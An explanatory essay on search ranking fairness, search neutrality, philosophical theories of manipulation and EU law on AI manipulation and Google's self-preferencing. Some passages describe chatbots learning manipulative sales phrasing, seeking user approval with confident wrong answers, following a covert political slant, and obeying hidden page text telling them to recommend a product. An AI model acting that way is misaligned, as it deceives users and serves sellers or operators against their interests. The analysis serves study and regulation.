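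Randomising also makes a ranking harder to audit, since two shoppers may see different orders even if the system is fair. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the draw to the user's identity, so that a person who repeats a query sees the same order. They do not think every ranked item has an equally strong claim to exposure. A job applicant's livelihood may depend on being seen, but a book in a library catalogue has little claim to exposure when a reader is looking for another book.

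### Mirroring the world or correcting it

Someone who searches for pictures of a "CEO" may treat the results as a sample of real chief executives. Singh and Joachims point out that sorting results by their probability of being relevant can make this sample badly misleading. Suppose 30% of chief executives are women, 30% of searchers want a picture of a woman and 70% want one of a man. Each picture of a man then has a 0.7 probability of being relevant and each picture of a woman has 0.3, so men fill the top of the page even though searchers' wishes match the real proportions. Spreading exposure in proportion to relevance would bring women back to the top.

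Singh and Joachims cite a 2015 study by Kay, Matuszek and Munson, which found that image results for a variety of occupations showed gender bias and that such bias affects what people believe about those occupations. This is a good reason to care about the proportions, but it does not determine the right ones. An operator could give weight according to the evidence by matching today's workforce, though it would have to choose which country's. It could instead come closer to balance by showing equal numbers of men and women, on the grounds that pictures of an unequal profession help to keep it unequal. The first policy better serves a person who wants to know how many chief executives are women, but a girl wondering whether she could become one might get more from the second.

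Some results fail under either policy. Phillips-Brown cites Noble's finding that search engines returned highly sexualised results for "Black girls", even to people not looking for such material. By mid-2024 the major search engines had stopped doing this, but they still returned sexualised results for "Thai girls" and "Argentinian girls". Operators may have fixed the query that drew publicity without fixing the general cause.

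### The argument over search neutrality

The academic debate started in 2000, when Introna and Nissenbaum argued in *Shaping the Web* that search engines systematically gave prominence to some types of site at the expense of others, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. They thought this conflicted with the ideals that had won the Web support, and doubted that the market would correct it. In one of their examples, as Phillips-Brown explains it, search engines of the time relied heavily on counting links. This overstated the relevance of sites with dominant voices, which attract more links than sites with minority voices. The complaint was about inaccuracy as well as unfairness, and an operator could answer it by measuring relevance better.

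Goldman (2006), in *Search Engine Bias and the Demise of Search Engine Utopianism*, agreed that search engines are biased and defended the bias as useful. Goldman argued that search companies are media companies, and that choosing which factors to count is an editorial judgement about what content is valuable. A shorter version for InformIT also lists apparent interventions in particular searches. In November 2005, for example, Google answered the query "Jew" with a special notice that the company was also disturbed by the results. Goldman worried most that the top result gets most of the attention, but predicted that personalised search would solve this by giving different people different top results. Chatbots' preference for well-known brands suggests that the problem remains. An operator also has to make some editorial choices, such as how to weigh informativeness against popularity,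 but this does not justify every choice, such as burying an exposé.

In *Federal Search Commission* (2008), Bracha and Pasquale argued for regulating search engines, which they saw as bottlenecks with extraordinary control over the flow of information. They also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech does not prevent the US government from restricting how operators manipulate results. In their view, a ranking expresses very little and is more like a pilot's navigation chart than a newspaper. Goldman, in *Pasquale & Bracha on Regulating Search Engines*, objected that they concentrated on deliberate, manual suppression of particular sites. Eugene Volokh and Donald Falk, by contrast, compare search engines to newspapers. In an extract on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, they argue that a search engine may highlight its own local reviews just as a newspaper may print its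 own television listings.

Adam and Shivaun Raff, the founders of the British price-comparison site Foundem, popularized the phrase "search neutrality". In June 2006, Foundem fell from Google's top three results to positions in the 70s, but it still ranked high on Yahoo's and Microsoft's search engines. The Raffs called for search engines to have no editorial policy except to give comprehensive, impartial results based solely on relevance.

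In *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality*, Grimmelmann (2010) replied that the demand for search neutrality was several different demands, and that most were either too vague to measure or measured the wrong thing. Treating all sites equally would defeat the purpose of searching: "Of course Google differentiates among sites—that's why we use it" (quoted on Goldman's blog). Foundem's high rank on Yahoo, in Grimmelmann's view, showed only that Yahoo had a different opinion. A search engine has to guess what many different people want, but a regulator needs an objective standard and would end up imposing one that users had not chosen. Grimmelmann also warned that websites compete viciously for attention and that users need search engines to protect them, so restraining search engines could leave users exposed to manipulation by publishers.

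The Raffs had a good reply, which Grimmelmann later quoted. They said that although many searches have no right answer, a genuine attempt to find the most relevant results must rule out arbitrary discrimination. *Dilemmas of Domination Google Faces* (2009), a post on another law blog, Balkinization, had already pointed out that Google might say neutral practices had sunk Foundem, but outsiders could not check. Both points concern the operator's reasons and do not require a single correct ranking. Grimmelmann's next proposal made those reasons the test.

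### The search engine as adviser

*Speech Engines* (Grimmelmann, 2014) describes two established views of search. In the conduit theory, a search engine should connect users to websites and otherwise not interfere. In the editor theory, it publishes its own opinions and may rank as it likes. Grimmelmann objects that both theories focus on the speakers and treat the user as an audience, although the user has typed a query and wants help with it. On his view, a search engine is more like a trusted adviser, which takes the user's goal as given, researches it, recommends some pages and leaves the decision to the user.

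Users need two things from an adviser, which Grimmelmann calls access and loyalty. Access means being able to use good search engines, and it gives no website a right to a particular rank. Loyalty matters because the operator knows far more about the available pages than the user does and could steer the user unnoticed. Grimmelmann borrows from the law on fiduciaries, people such as trustees and lawyers who must put someone else's interests first. By analogy, an operator should not let a conflict of interest shape its results, return results it knows to be poor, or hide important facts about how it ranks. Users can waive these duties only if they know what they are agreeing to.

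The theory depends on distinguishing two kinds of opinion. If Ana prefers one chair review to another, that is a matter of taste and nobody can prove her wrong. The operator's ranking is an opinion about what Ana and everyone else who types the query will find relevant, much like a forecast of tomorrow's weather. A wrong forecast can be an honest mistake, but a forecaster who announces sunshine while expecting rain is lying. Similarly, an operator wrongs its users when it gives them a ranking in knowing or reckless disregard of its own standards for judging what they want. The test compares the ranking with what the operator itself believed, so nobody has to establish the correct order.

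A credit rating is hard to prove false because it is a prediction on a vague scale, but some US courts have let investors sue an agency for issuing a rating that it did not believe. By the same standard, if some people prefer Foundem and others prefer its rival Nextag, Google may put either first, but it acts dishonestly if its own assessment favours Nextag and it puts Foundem first anyway. This is true whether an employee moves the page by hand or writes software that does so.

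The evidence would include the operator's surveys of user satisfaction and its procedures for turning them into rankings. Operators keep these secret, so Grimmelmann suggests that enforcement may need a regulator with the power to demand documents. An operator could not escape this by disclaiming any promise of relevance, since a search engine without relevance would be useless. It would have to disclose what besides relevance affects its rankings.

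Critics of a draft asked how far the duty would extend. One objection, recorded in notes on Tushnet's blog (2013), was that if trust is enough to make someone a fiduciary, the review site Yelp might be one too. According to the same notes, Grimmelmann thought a change Google made to its ranking in August 2012 served neither users' interests nor a legal requirement, but he conceded that it would probably pass the test because of the influence of copyright law.

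The theory also leaves out people other than the user. A search for pirated films can give the user exactly what they want and still harm the films' makers, and Grimmelmann accepts that other laws have to deal with this. The adviser theory also gives publishers no claim of their own. Singh and Joachims would see a possible unfairness if ErgoChair's page were almost as relevant as a rival's but always came second. Under the adviser theory, ErgoChair would have no complaint as long as the operator honestly believed in the order.

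In 2007 Eric Schmidt, then head of Google, said the company wanted to answer questions like "What job shall I take?" Grimmelmann considered this a threat to loyalty even if users were satisfied, because an adviser should not take over the user's decision. A chatbot that names one best chair comes closer to making the decision than a list of links does, although the shopper asked for a single answer and can ignore it.

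### When the operator believes its own slant

Suppose a search engine's staff sincerely support a political party, and its results about taxes favour pages that agree with that party. Under the adviser theory, whether the staff have wronged anyone depends on exactly what they believe.

They may think the party's pages are true and important, and still know from their own surveys that most searchers find other pages more useful. Their politics are sincere, but the ranking does not reflect their judgement of relevance. If they present it as a ranking by relevance, they are deceiving their users, and a good cause does not excuse the deception.

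A search engine could announce its slant. Grimmelmann discusses SeekFind, a search engine that openly offered results in keeping with Christian theology. He argues that it was not imposing a Christian standard on other people, because it served Christian users who wanted that standard. The same argument could apply to a search engine that openly served a political party's supporters.

The hardest case is an operator that honestly believes its slanted results are what searchers in general find most useful. It might be reckless if it ignored surveys showing otherwise. But suppose it recruits raters who resemble its staff, without noticing that they share the same politics. The surveys then favor the slanted results, and the operator bases its ranking on the surveys, so it shows what it believes is most useful. This operator passes Grimmelmann's test, because he lets operators set their own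 criteria for quality.

Phillips-Brown's definition would still count the operator as biased. An outside value can play a role without anybody intending it, as when a teacher unconsciously gives higher marks to the children of the university's donors. Judged by its stated aim of relevance, the search engine is not neutral, even though nobody has lied. This describes the case better but is harder to prove. A critic would have to show that politics, rather than an honest difference of opinion about usefulness, produced the order. One could compare how the engine ranks similar pages from opposing parties over many queries, using judges who do not share the staff's views.

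Grimmelmann tentatively suggests a stricter rule for regulators. An operator might have to show that a disputed practice improves relevance for users, even if it had disclosed the practice in the small print. The sincere operator would produce its surveys as evidence. The regulator would then have to decide whether the raters were a fair sample of the search engine's users, and could no longer use the operator's own beliefs as the baseline.

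## What separates manipulation from persuasion

A search engine may be biased without anyone lying if its staff sincerely believe in its slanted results. Whether it also manipulates its users depends on what manipulation is. Philosophers have proposed several accounts, and AI researchers and the European Commission have recently added their own. These accounts concern influence on people, but in disputes about search, "manipulation" often refers to tricks that publishers use to influence software.

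### Gaming a system and misleading a person

In 1978 the philosopher Joel Rudinow described a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward and fools a police officer into thinking he is about to kill himself. The officer takes him to hospital and requests his admission. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but her hospital's rules oblige her to admit him anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) observes that the man gave the officer a false belief but got past the psychiatrist by "gaming the system".

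Gaming a ranking system is different from misleading the people who use it. Suppose ErgoChair pays other sites to link to its page, and the page really is the most useful one for the query. ErgoChair has gamed the search engine, but shoppers learn nothing false from the page. Conversely, a chatbot operator misleads shoppers if it takes money to recommend a chair and presents the recommendation as its own judgment, even though its system is working as intended.

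Gaming a ranking and manipulating a searcher harm different people. Gaming a ranking harms the operator and the publishers who followed its rules, even if every searcher is satisfied. Google's definition of spam covers both deceiving users and manipulating its systems, so a breach of its rules does not show that a user was misled. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) also separates the two. Machine learning researchers use "strategic manipulation" to mean people changing their behaviour to get a better result from a system, and the paper sets this aside to study influence on humans.

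Someone can manipulate a person by changing only that person's surroundings. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago leaves a handkerchief where it will make Othello falsely suspect his wife. Similarly, a chair seller that tampers with a ranking acts only on software, but may do so to make shoppers think its chair is the most relevant.

### Going around reason

Persuasion, at its best, gives people reasons and lets them weigh those reasons. Manipulation can also depend on people's reasoning. A politician with no religious belief who quotes the Bible to religious voters needs them to reason that he shares their values, and misleading search results depend on people who read, compare and decide. A definition of manipulation as influence that bypasses reasoning would therefore cover very little if taken literally. It would cover a subliminal message that made people buy a drink without thinking about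 it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that popular accounts almost certainly exaggerate the power of such messages.

A looser definition that counts every non-rational influence as manipulation is too broad. A gruesome photograph on a cigarette packet may give smokers no new information, and a job applicant's suit is weak evidence of how they will work, yet neither seems manipulative. One reply is that emotions can be part of reasoning, since fear is a sensible response to cancer. But the definition then depends on deciding which emotional appeals are legitimate, which is close to the question it was meant to settle.

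The philosopher Massimo Renzo offers a better version, in which manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons, so that those people do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. This fits search well, because a shopper who trusts the top result is reasoning sensibly if position usually reflects relevance, and a seller who corrupts the ranking uses that reasoning against the shopper. The account still has to specify which reasons count. If a chatbot steers Ben away from the cheap chair he asked for and towards one that is better for his back, it interferes with his response to one reason and helps him respond to another.

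### Trickery and pressure

In 1996 Robert Noggle proposed that there are standards for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that manipulating someone means trying to make theirs fall short. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not fit the situation. Attention falls short if it goes to something less relevant to the choice, so on this account a ranking can mislead people even if it contains no false sentences.

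Supporters of the trickery account disagree about whose standards apply. Noggle's 1996 version uses the influencer's own, so the search engine's sincere staff do not manipulate anyone, because they think their results direct attention where it belongs. Others use an objective standard, under which the staff might be manipulating people if their political views are mistaken. An objective standard protects users better, but it risks treating an honest error as manipulation, and someone must first decide which political views are correct.

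The main counterexamples to the trickery account are nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail. A teenager can nag for a phone without deceiving anyone. Some philosophers therefore count pressure that falls short of coercion as manipulation. In an example by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a patient takes a drug because refusing would upset the doctor. Pressure cannot explain all manipulation, since misdirection involves none, and most defenders of the pressure account claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

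Noggle replied in 2025 with a broader theory in which all manipulation works by inducing mistakes. Trickery produces a faulty belief or emotion, and pressure makes people act against their better judgement. But a parent who gives in to pressure and buys the phone may not be making a mistake, having reasonably decided that a quiet house is worth the price. Pressure is rare in a list of links, but a chatbot has more opportunity to apply it because it can keep returning to a product the shopper has already rejected.

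### Hidden influence

The best-known account of online manipulation is *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), which defines it as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become so. A companion article, *Online Manipulation* (2019), mentions reports that Facebook let advertisers target vulnerable teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless".

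Some manipulation is as open as persuasion and coercion usually are, so this account does not always distinguish it from them. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows Anne Barnhill's example of Janice, who has booked a trip to New York. Her father repeatedly tells her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she cancels out of guilt, even though she can see what he is doing. Klenk adds the example of Zaire, an online marketing expert who gets more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why they appear, yet begins to doubt her decision not to plan for children.

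Defenders could say that the manipulator's intentions must be hidden, but Zaire knows that the advertisers want her money. Defenders could also deny that the advertisements manipulate her, which is easier to accept than denying that Mike's guilt trip is manipulative.

Klenk's other objection, which does not rely on intuitions about examples, is that if manipulation has to stay hidden, it stops being manipulation when the target notices. Whether a car salesman who flatters a customer is manipulative would then depend on how alert the customer is, even though the salesman does the same thing either way. Klenk also worries that the definition would encourage governments to educate the public when they should be restraining manipulators. Defining manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence would solve the problem of the alert customer but not that of the guilt trip, and Klenk notes that Susser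 and colleagues explicitly reject this change.

The definition may also be too broad for search. Carroll and colleagues point out that many AI systems may already count as covert because people understand so little about how they work. Hardly anyone who uses Google could explain why a particular page came third. Only the definition's other condition, that the influence exploits a weakness, can keep every ranking from counting as manipulation. It is unclear whether trusting the top result is a weakness or a sensible habit.

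The effects of position may be unavoidable, since something has to come first, but that does not justify an operator choosing an order to exploit people's habits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about "nudges", small changes in how choices appear that steer people without removing options. Passengers on a crowded train cannot avoid bumping into each other, but that does not permit a job applicant to shove a rival out of the door just as it closes.

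### Indifference to reasons

On Klenk's own account, manipulation depends on how the influencer chooses a method. Someone manipulates another person if they aim to make that person do, think or feel something, and don't care whether their method reveals any reasons the person may have for it. In effect, they would have used the method even if it revealed none. Marketers who choose baby advertisements only because they produce sales are therefore manipulating, whether or not the people they target see through the advertisements.

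Klenk first called this carelessness. In a later post, *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk uses "indifference" instead, because "carelessness" wrongly suggested lazy people, when many manipulators plan with great care. Klenk argues that people often share fake news to show which group they belong to. They may not particularly want anyone to believe a falsehood, but they aren't trying to reveal reasons either.

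The difficulty is that this account covers so much behaviour. Klenk accepts that parents who use whatever method works to get a small child to bed are manipulating the child. The applicant in a suit is presumably manipulating too. Klenk replies that manipulation is morally neutral and that whether it is wrong is a separate question. This is consistent, but it makes the charge of manipulation weaker, because showing that a chatbot manipulates its users would not show that it does anything wrong.

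The account may also miss some cases. Klenk says it covers Janice's father, Mike, but in Barnhill's story, Mike believes that Janice ought to feel guilty. If he mentions his fear because he thinks it is a good reason for her to stay at home, and would not have used guilt otherwise, he is not indifferent to her reasons.

Some philosophers doubt that any definition will work. Shlomo Cohen treats manipulation as a matter of degree, with cases closer to or further from clear examples. Barnhill suggests that in practical disputes, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature that prompts the complaint and asking whether that kind of influence is objectionable. This advice is useful for search, where people who disagree about what counts as manipulation may still agree that a hidden payment is wrong.

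### Definitions for AI systems

Carroll and colleagues identify four elements that a definition of manipulation by AI might include. Take a chatbot whose developers train it to earn users' approval:

- There is an incentive if changing what people think or do earns the system more reward in training. The researchers represent this as a diagram of causes. If a path runs from the chatbot's words through the user's reaction to the reward, the incentive exists. A confident tone might win approval even for wrong answers.
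- There is intent if the system behaves as though it were planning to produce that effect. One proposed test asks whether it had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw it and benefited from it.
- Covertness is the degree to which users are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise.

Judging harm, the last element, again requires choosing a baseline. To decide whether a system harmed people by changing their political views, we have to estimate how those views would have developed without it. The comparison could be with a rival's system, a random selection of content or no system at all. But if the definition left out harm and counted all intentional influence as manipulation, it would include an AI tutor that chooses exercises to improve a pupil's mathematics.

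Carroll's team does not settle on one combination, but thinks covertness is probably necessary, since people who knowingly accept an influence are being persuaded and people who knowingly resist it are being coerced. Guilt trips are hard to fit into this division. For that reason, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), who use incentives, intent and covertness to interpret the EU's legislation in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, warn that covertness is only a rough guide.

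*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, adopts a framework from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed and colleagues, 2024). The framework defines persuasion as any attempt to change beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion is open about its goals and offers facts and sound reasons that people can examine. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens people's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information.

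On this view, manipulation always does a "process harm" because it disrespects the person's judgement, but it does an "outcome harm" only if it succeeds and the change is bad for the person. In the team's experiments with 10,101 participants, how often a model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how likely it was to change people's minds or behaviour.

Definitions of manipulation based only on its effects or only on its methods can mislead. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) treats a significant shift in opinion as a sign of "successful persuasion and manipulation", and reports success rates of 82% to 99% for models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. By this measure, an honest argument that changed someone's mind would count the same as a lie that did. *CogManip* (2026) instead checks for 15 strategies, such as false urgency. To identify fabrication,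 it compares the model's reasoning with its reply and looks for cases where the model has no solid evidence but gives the user specific false information. A list like this is easier to check, but the fabrication rule would not cover a one-sided selection of true facts.

Other recent definitions are close to the philosophers'. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as exploiting vulnerabilities in people's judgement, often covertly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that experts often define it as influencing people to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. That standard is demanding for search, since few users fully understand how any ranking influences them.

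### When nobody chose the effect

Suppose a shopping chatbot tries many ways of phrasing its recommendations and keeps those that lead to the most sales. After a month it tells hesitant shoppers that most people regret waiting. No employee wrote that sentence or knew about it. If a salesperson had chosen to say it without evidence, we would probably call it manipulation.

The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that people can manipulate by aiming at a result and being reckless about how they get it. Her account fits the company, which wanted sales and did not check how the chatbot was making them. Klenk's test gives a similar result if the company did not care whether the phrases revealed reasons to buy. Baron's view is a compromise between requiring no intent and requiring intent in the human sense. With no intent requirement, the chatbot manipulates shoppers, but an accidental effect might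 count as well. If human intent is required, nobody has manipulated anyone, and companies could avoid the charge by leaving the choice of methods to software.

*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several places to look for intent: the designers, the product or service, the user, and the system's foreseeable effects, though the last is closer to negligence. These can conflict. For example, the designers may have wanted to help shoppers, while the service earns a commission on every sale and anyone could have foreseen that it would learn to pressure people to buy.

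Chatbots' tendency to recommend popular brands seems different. A model could acquire it because those brands appear often in its training text, without anyone wanting them to benefit or any reward for favouring them. That would be bias, but hardly manipulation if manipulation requires intent or recklessness. It might become manipulation if the operator discovered the tendency and kept it to please advertisers.

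### The European Union's ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited some manipulative AI since 2 February 2025. Breaches of Article 5 can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of annual global turnover, according to Pingen (2025). The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission reads the ban, although only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The ban applies only if four conditions are all met, with a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm.

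The rule applies only to those who place an AI system on the EU market, put it into service or use it. They include chatbot operators and businesses that build services on their models. A seller who only writes a web page does not supply the chatbot that reads the page, and it would be hard to argue that the seller uses the chatbot.

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation applies only to systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The Commission's original proposal mentioned only subliminal ones, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Parliament sought to add the others. Subliminal techniques work beyond a person's awareness. The Commission's examples include images that flash by too quickly to notice and misdirection, which draws attention to some content so that people miss other content. A ranking could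 do this, but an ordinary list that users can scroll through seems far from what the Commission has in mind.

No human has to intend the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully" in the ban. The Commission says a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or by gaming human feedback. Incidental behaviour does not count if the provider has taken appropriate precautions. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. A chatbot's accidental falsehoods may fall outside the ban if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards, and the system is not meant for sensitive areas such as health or elections.

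**Distorted behaviour.** The technique must appreciably impair, or aim to impair, people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The Commission borrows from EU consumer law, which usually considers the average consumer and recognises that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision. An answer could therefore meet this condition by hiding a payment, even if every sentence in it were true.

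The distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and the Commission considers how severe and lasting it is and how vulnerable the affected people are. This excludes most disputes about shopping, such as when a person pays €40 too much for a chair. The number of people affected also matters, but under the guidelines the effect on individuals must always be significant, so a million small overpayments may not be enough.

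The Act's ban on manipulation could apply to a chatbot that causes significant financial harm by offering fraudulent products, which is one of the Commission's examples. It could also apply to a chatbot that steers patients away from effective treatment because a clinic has secretly paid for the recommendation. It is much less likely to apply to an operator that lists its own shop first. Akbulut and colleagues note that the Act defines manipulation mainly by its outcome, so the ban does not cover an attempt that neither caused nor was likely to cause significant harm, however objectionable the method.

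A changed vote does not fit easily into any of the four kinds of harm, although under the guidelines these may combine with broader harms to society. Separate rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including those intended to influence elections or how people vote. Operators may offer such systems in the EU only after a risk assessment, according to European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked*. The Commission's draft guidelines on these rules exclude general recommender systems that also recommend political content, and general-purpose AI with sufficient safeguards against influencing elections. Intention matters under the draft, and proof that the influence worked is not required, according to the same organisation's *Guidelines on High Risk Ai systems* (2026). An operator that secretly told its chatbot to favour a party would therefore have trouble relying on the exclusion.

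### Six cases

The accounts are easier to compare on particular cases:

1. ErgoChair adds true statistics about its chair to its page, hoping that chatbots will quote them.
2. ErgoChair hides text on its page that only machines read, telling chatbots to recommend the chair, and a chatbot does.
3. A search engine lists its own furniture shop first, as an ordinary result.
4. A clearly labelled advertisement gives the chair's price and shows a smiling office worker.
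5. ErgoChair secretly pays a chatbot's operator, and the chatbot describes the chair more warmly, though every sentence is true.
6. An operator secretly instructs its chatbot to favour one party's arguments about tax, using only true facts.

In the table, "depends" means that the case leaves out something needed to reach a verdict. The row for reason uses Renzo's version, and the row for trickery uses the influencer's own standards. The table requires all four of Carroll's elements and applies them to whoever arranged the influence, although the researchers were concerned with AI systems that manipulate without human intent.

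| | True statistics | Hidden text | Own shop first | Labelled advertisement | Secret payment | Secret slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games a system | Depends | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Turns reason against the person | No | Yes | Depends | No | Yes | Depends |
| Trickery | No | Yes | Depends | No | Yes | Depends |
| Pressure | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Hidden influence | Depends | Yes | Depends | No | Yes | Yes |
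| Indifference to reasons | Depends | Yes | Depends | Yes | Yes | Depends |
| Carroll's four elements | No | If harmful | Depends | No | If harmful | If harmful |
| Akbulut's definition | No | Yes | Depends | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act ban | No | Unlikely | Unlikely | No | If harm is significant | Unclear |

The accounts largely agree that the hidden text and the secret payment are manipulation. In both cases, shoppers take a recommendation for the chatbot's own assessment when something else produced it. Even if the chair is good and every sentence is true, shoppers are still misled about why the chatbot recommended it. The AI Act is the main exception, because its ban on manipulation requires significant harm, and buying the wrong chair does not meet that threshold.

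The accounts differ on the true statistics because of ErgoChair's motive. If the firm would have added anything that chatbots tend to quote, informative or not, it was indifferent to shoppers' reasons, and the page is manipulative by Klenk's test. This seems wrong, because the same figure would be manipulative on one site but not on another, even though shoppers could check and use it equally well on both. The hidden-influence account has a similar problem. Shoppers cannot tell that the firm added the figure to attract machines, but the figure is in plain view and exploits no obvious weakness.

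True statements can also be used to manipulate, however. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who discourages a traveller from boarding a plane by mentioning real recent crashes. If ErgoChair had ten test results and published only the one that favoured its chair, the page would also be manipulative under the trickery account.

When the operator ranks its own shop first, most of the verdicts depend on whether it thinks the shop belongs there. If its own assessments favour a rival, it is using people's trust in the ranking against them, and it also fails Grimmelmann's test of honesty. If it sincerely rates its shop highest, it is not tricking users by its own standards. Under the hidden-influence account, the verdict depends instead on whether users can easily see both who owns the shop and whether ownership affected its position.

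Only under Klenk's test does the labelled advertisement count as manipulative, because the advertiser probably chose the smile for its effect on sales. The account's moral neutrality helps here, since an advertisement can be manipulative under it without being wrong. If the picture suggested that the chair cured back pain, and the advertiser knew it did not, the advertisement would also be manipulative under the trickery account. The conclusion that the advertisement is not hidden influence assumes that people notice the label.

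The accounts' most important disagreement is over the secret political slant. Suppose the operator believes that the party's arguments are the best ones and that voters ought to hear them. It is then not indifferent to voters' reasons, and by its own standards it is not giving them false beliefs about tax. Under the accounts that look at the influencer's attitude, the slant might therefore not count as manipulation, but under the hidden-influence account and Akbulut's definition it does, because it is secret. The second group is more convincing if voters expect an impartial answer, because the operator knows that this expectation is false and relies on it. Even by Noggle's test, the operator would then be tricking voters about the chatbot, if not about tax.

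Akbulut's experiments also show how hard such a slant would be to detect. In one condition, the researchers gave the model a covert goal but told it not to invent information or deceive participants. They measured the process of manipulation by counting manipulative techniques in the model's answers. A slanted answer made of true statements might contain few such techniques, even though the secret instruction violates the openness that the researchers require of rational persuasion. An auditor would need to see the instruction or compare the chatbot's answers about opposing parties.

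## Search companies that rank their own services

Under most philosophical accounts of manipulation, whether a search engine manipulates users by ranking its own furniture shop first depends on what its staff believe about the shop. Their beliefs matter less in competition law, which focuses on whether an operator treats its own service better than similar services from other companies. This is known as self-preferencing. The leading case concerns price comparison. Foundem, a price-comparison site, was among the first to complain about Google to the European Commission, in 2009.

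### How Google placed its shopping service

A price-comparison service takes the name of a product and returns offers from many shops. Google started one in the United States in 2002 under the name Froogle, brought it to Europe in 2004 and later renamed it Google Shopping. The service did badly at first, and an internal Google document from 2006 included the line "Froogle simply doesn't work," which the European Commission quoted when it announced its decision in 2017.

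Starting in 2008, Google showed Europeans offers from its own service in a box with pictures and prices, at or near the top of the results page. The box was exempt from the formulas that ranked ordinary web pages, including those of Foundem and other rivals, which could appear only as plain links. Some of these formulas pushed down sites with little original content, so comparison sites, which mostly repeat what shops have written, fell a long way. The Commission found that even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, only on page four.

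Few shoppers click past the first page. In the Commission's data, the ten results on that page received about 95% of clicks on ordinary results, and the first result on page two received about 1%. Some of that gap could arise because better pages tend to rank higher. But the Commission also had evidence that moving the same page from first to third place roughly halved its clicks.

In June 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for abusing its dominant position by systematically favouring its own comparison service, as the trade news site PYMNTS recounts. The Commission objected that Google had used its power in general search to get ahead in a different market, by giving its own service a place and a design that no rival could earn. It did not object to the box itself, or to demoting pages with little original content. The Commission's reasoning compares Google's treatment of rivals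 with its treatment of its own service, so no one has to decide which comparison service was best.

Google replied that it was improving its results. It argued that someone who searches for a camera wants to see cameras and prices, and that a link to another site's search page only adds a step. It also said that it could check the offers in its own database but not those in a rival's, and that comparison sites were losing shoppers to Amazon. These are good arguments for showing a box, but they are weaker as explanations of why rivals could not appear in it. In 2021 the General Court, the EU's lower court, observed that a rival's result could never get the same position and display, however relevant it was. The court also held that Google had not shown benefits large enough to outweigh the harm to competition.

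Google lost its last appeal in September 2024, when the Court of Justice upheld that judgment, as The New Daily (2024) reported. The Court said that a dominant company does not automatically break the law by favouring its own products, and based its decision on the circumstances of the case. Comparison sites depended on visitors from Google, people concentrate on the first few results, and the sites could not replace the visitors they lost. A furniture shop that finds most of its customers elsewhere would have had a much weaker case.

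### The Digital Markets Act

Fifteen years passed between Foundem's complaint and the final judgment. EU legislators wrote the Digital Markets Act partly to avoid such delays. Under Article 6(5), a company the Commission has designated a "gatekeeper" may not favour its own services over similar ones from other companies when it crawls and indexes the web or ranks results. It must also rank on transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions. The Commission no longer has to show that rivals lost visitors, and a gatekeeper cannot defend itself by showing that the arrangement has benefits.

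The article has applied to Google Search since 7 March 2024. Google maintained in its compliance reports that the changes it had made by that date were sufficient, according to the European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026). On 23 July 2026 the Commission decided that they were not and fined Google €460 million for self-preferencing in search. On the same day, it fined Google another €430 million for restricting how app developers on Google Play can direct customers to offers elsewhere.

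*Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) describes the decision's test, which has three conditions: Google offers a service that is distinct from its search engine and appears with the search results, other companies offer similar services that Google also ranks there, and Google treats its own service more favourably.

Much depends on what counts as a distinct service, because an operator can always describe a box of flights as a better kind of search result. The Commission starts from the legal definition of a search engine, a service that lets people query, in principle, all websites. When people are looking to buy something, a box counts as a distinct service if they can filter and compare competing offers in it. For other queries, it counts as one if they can use it for something unrelated to searching, such as translating a phrase. A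 box can also qualify, whatever people can do with it, if Google fills it from a pool of sources chosen in advance, because it is then not searching all websites.

Google's sports results count as a separate service on this last ground because they come mostly from licensed data, while sites such as Kicker.de have to compete as ordinary results. The solitaire game that appears when someone searches for "play solitaire" also counts on this ground, because Google codes the game itself. The other seven services are shopping, flights, trains, hotels, local places, Google Maps and translation.

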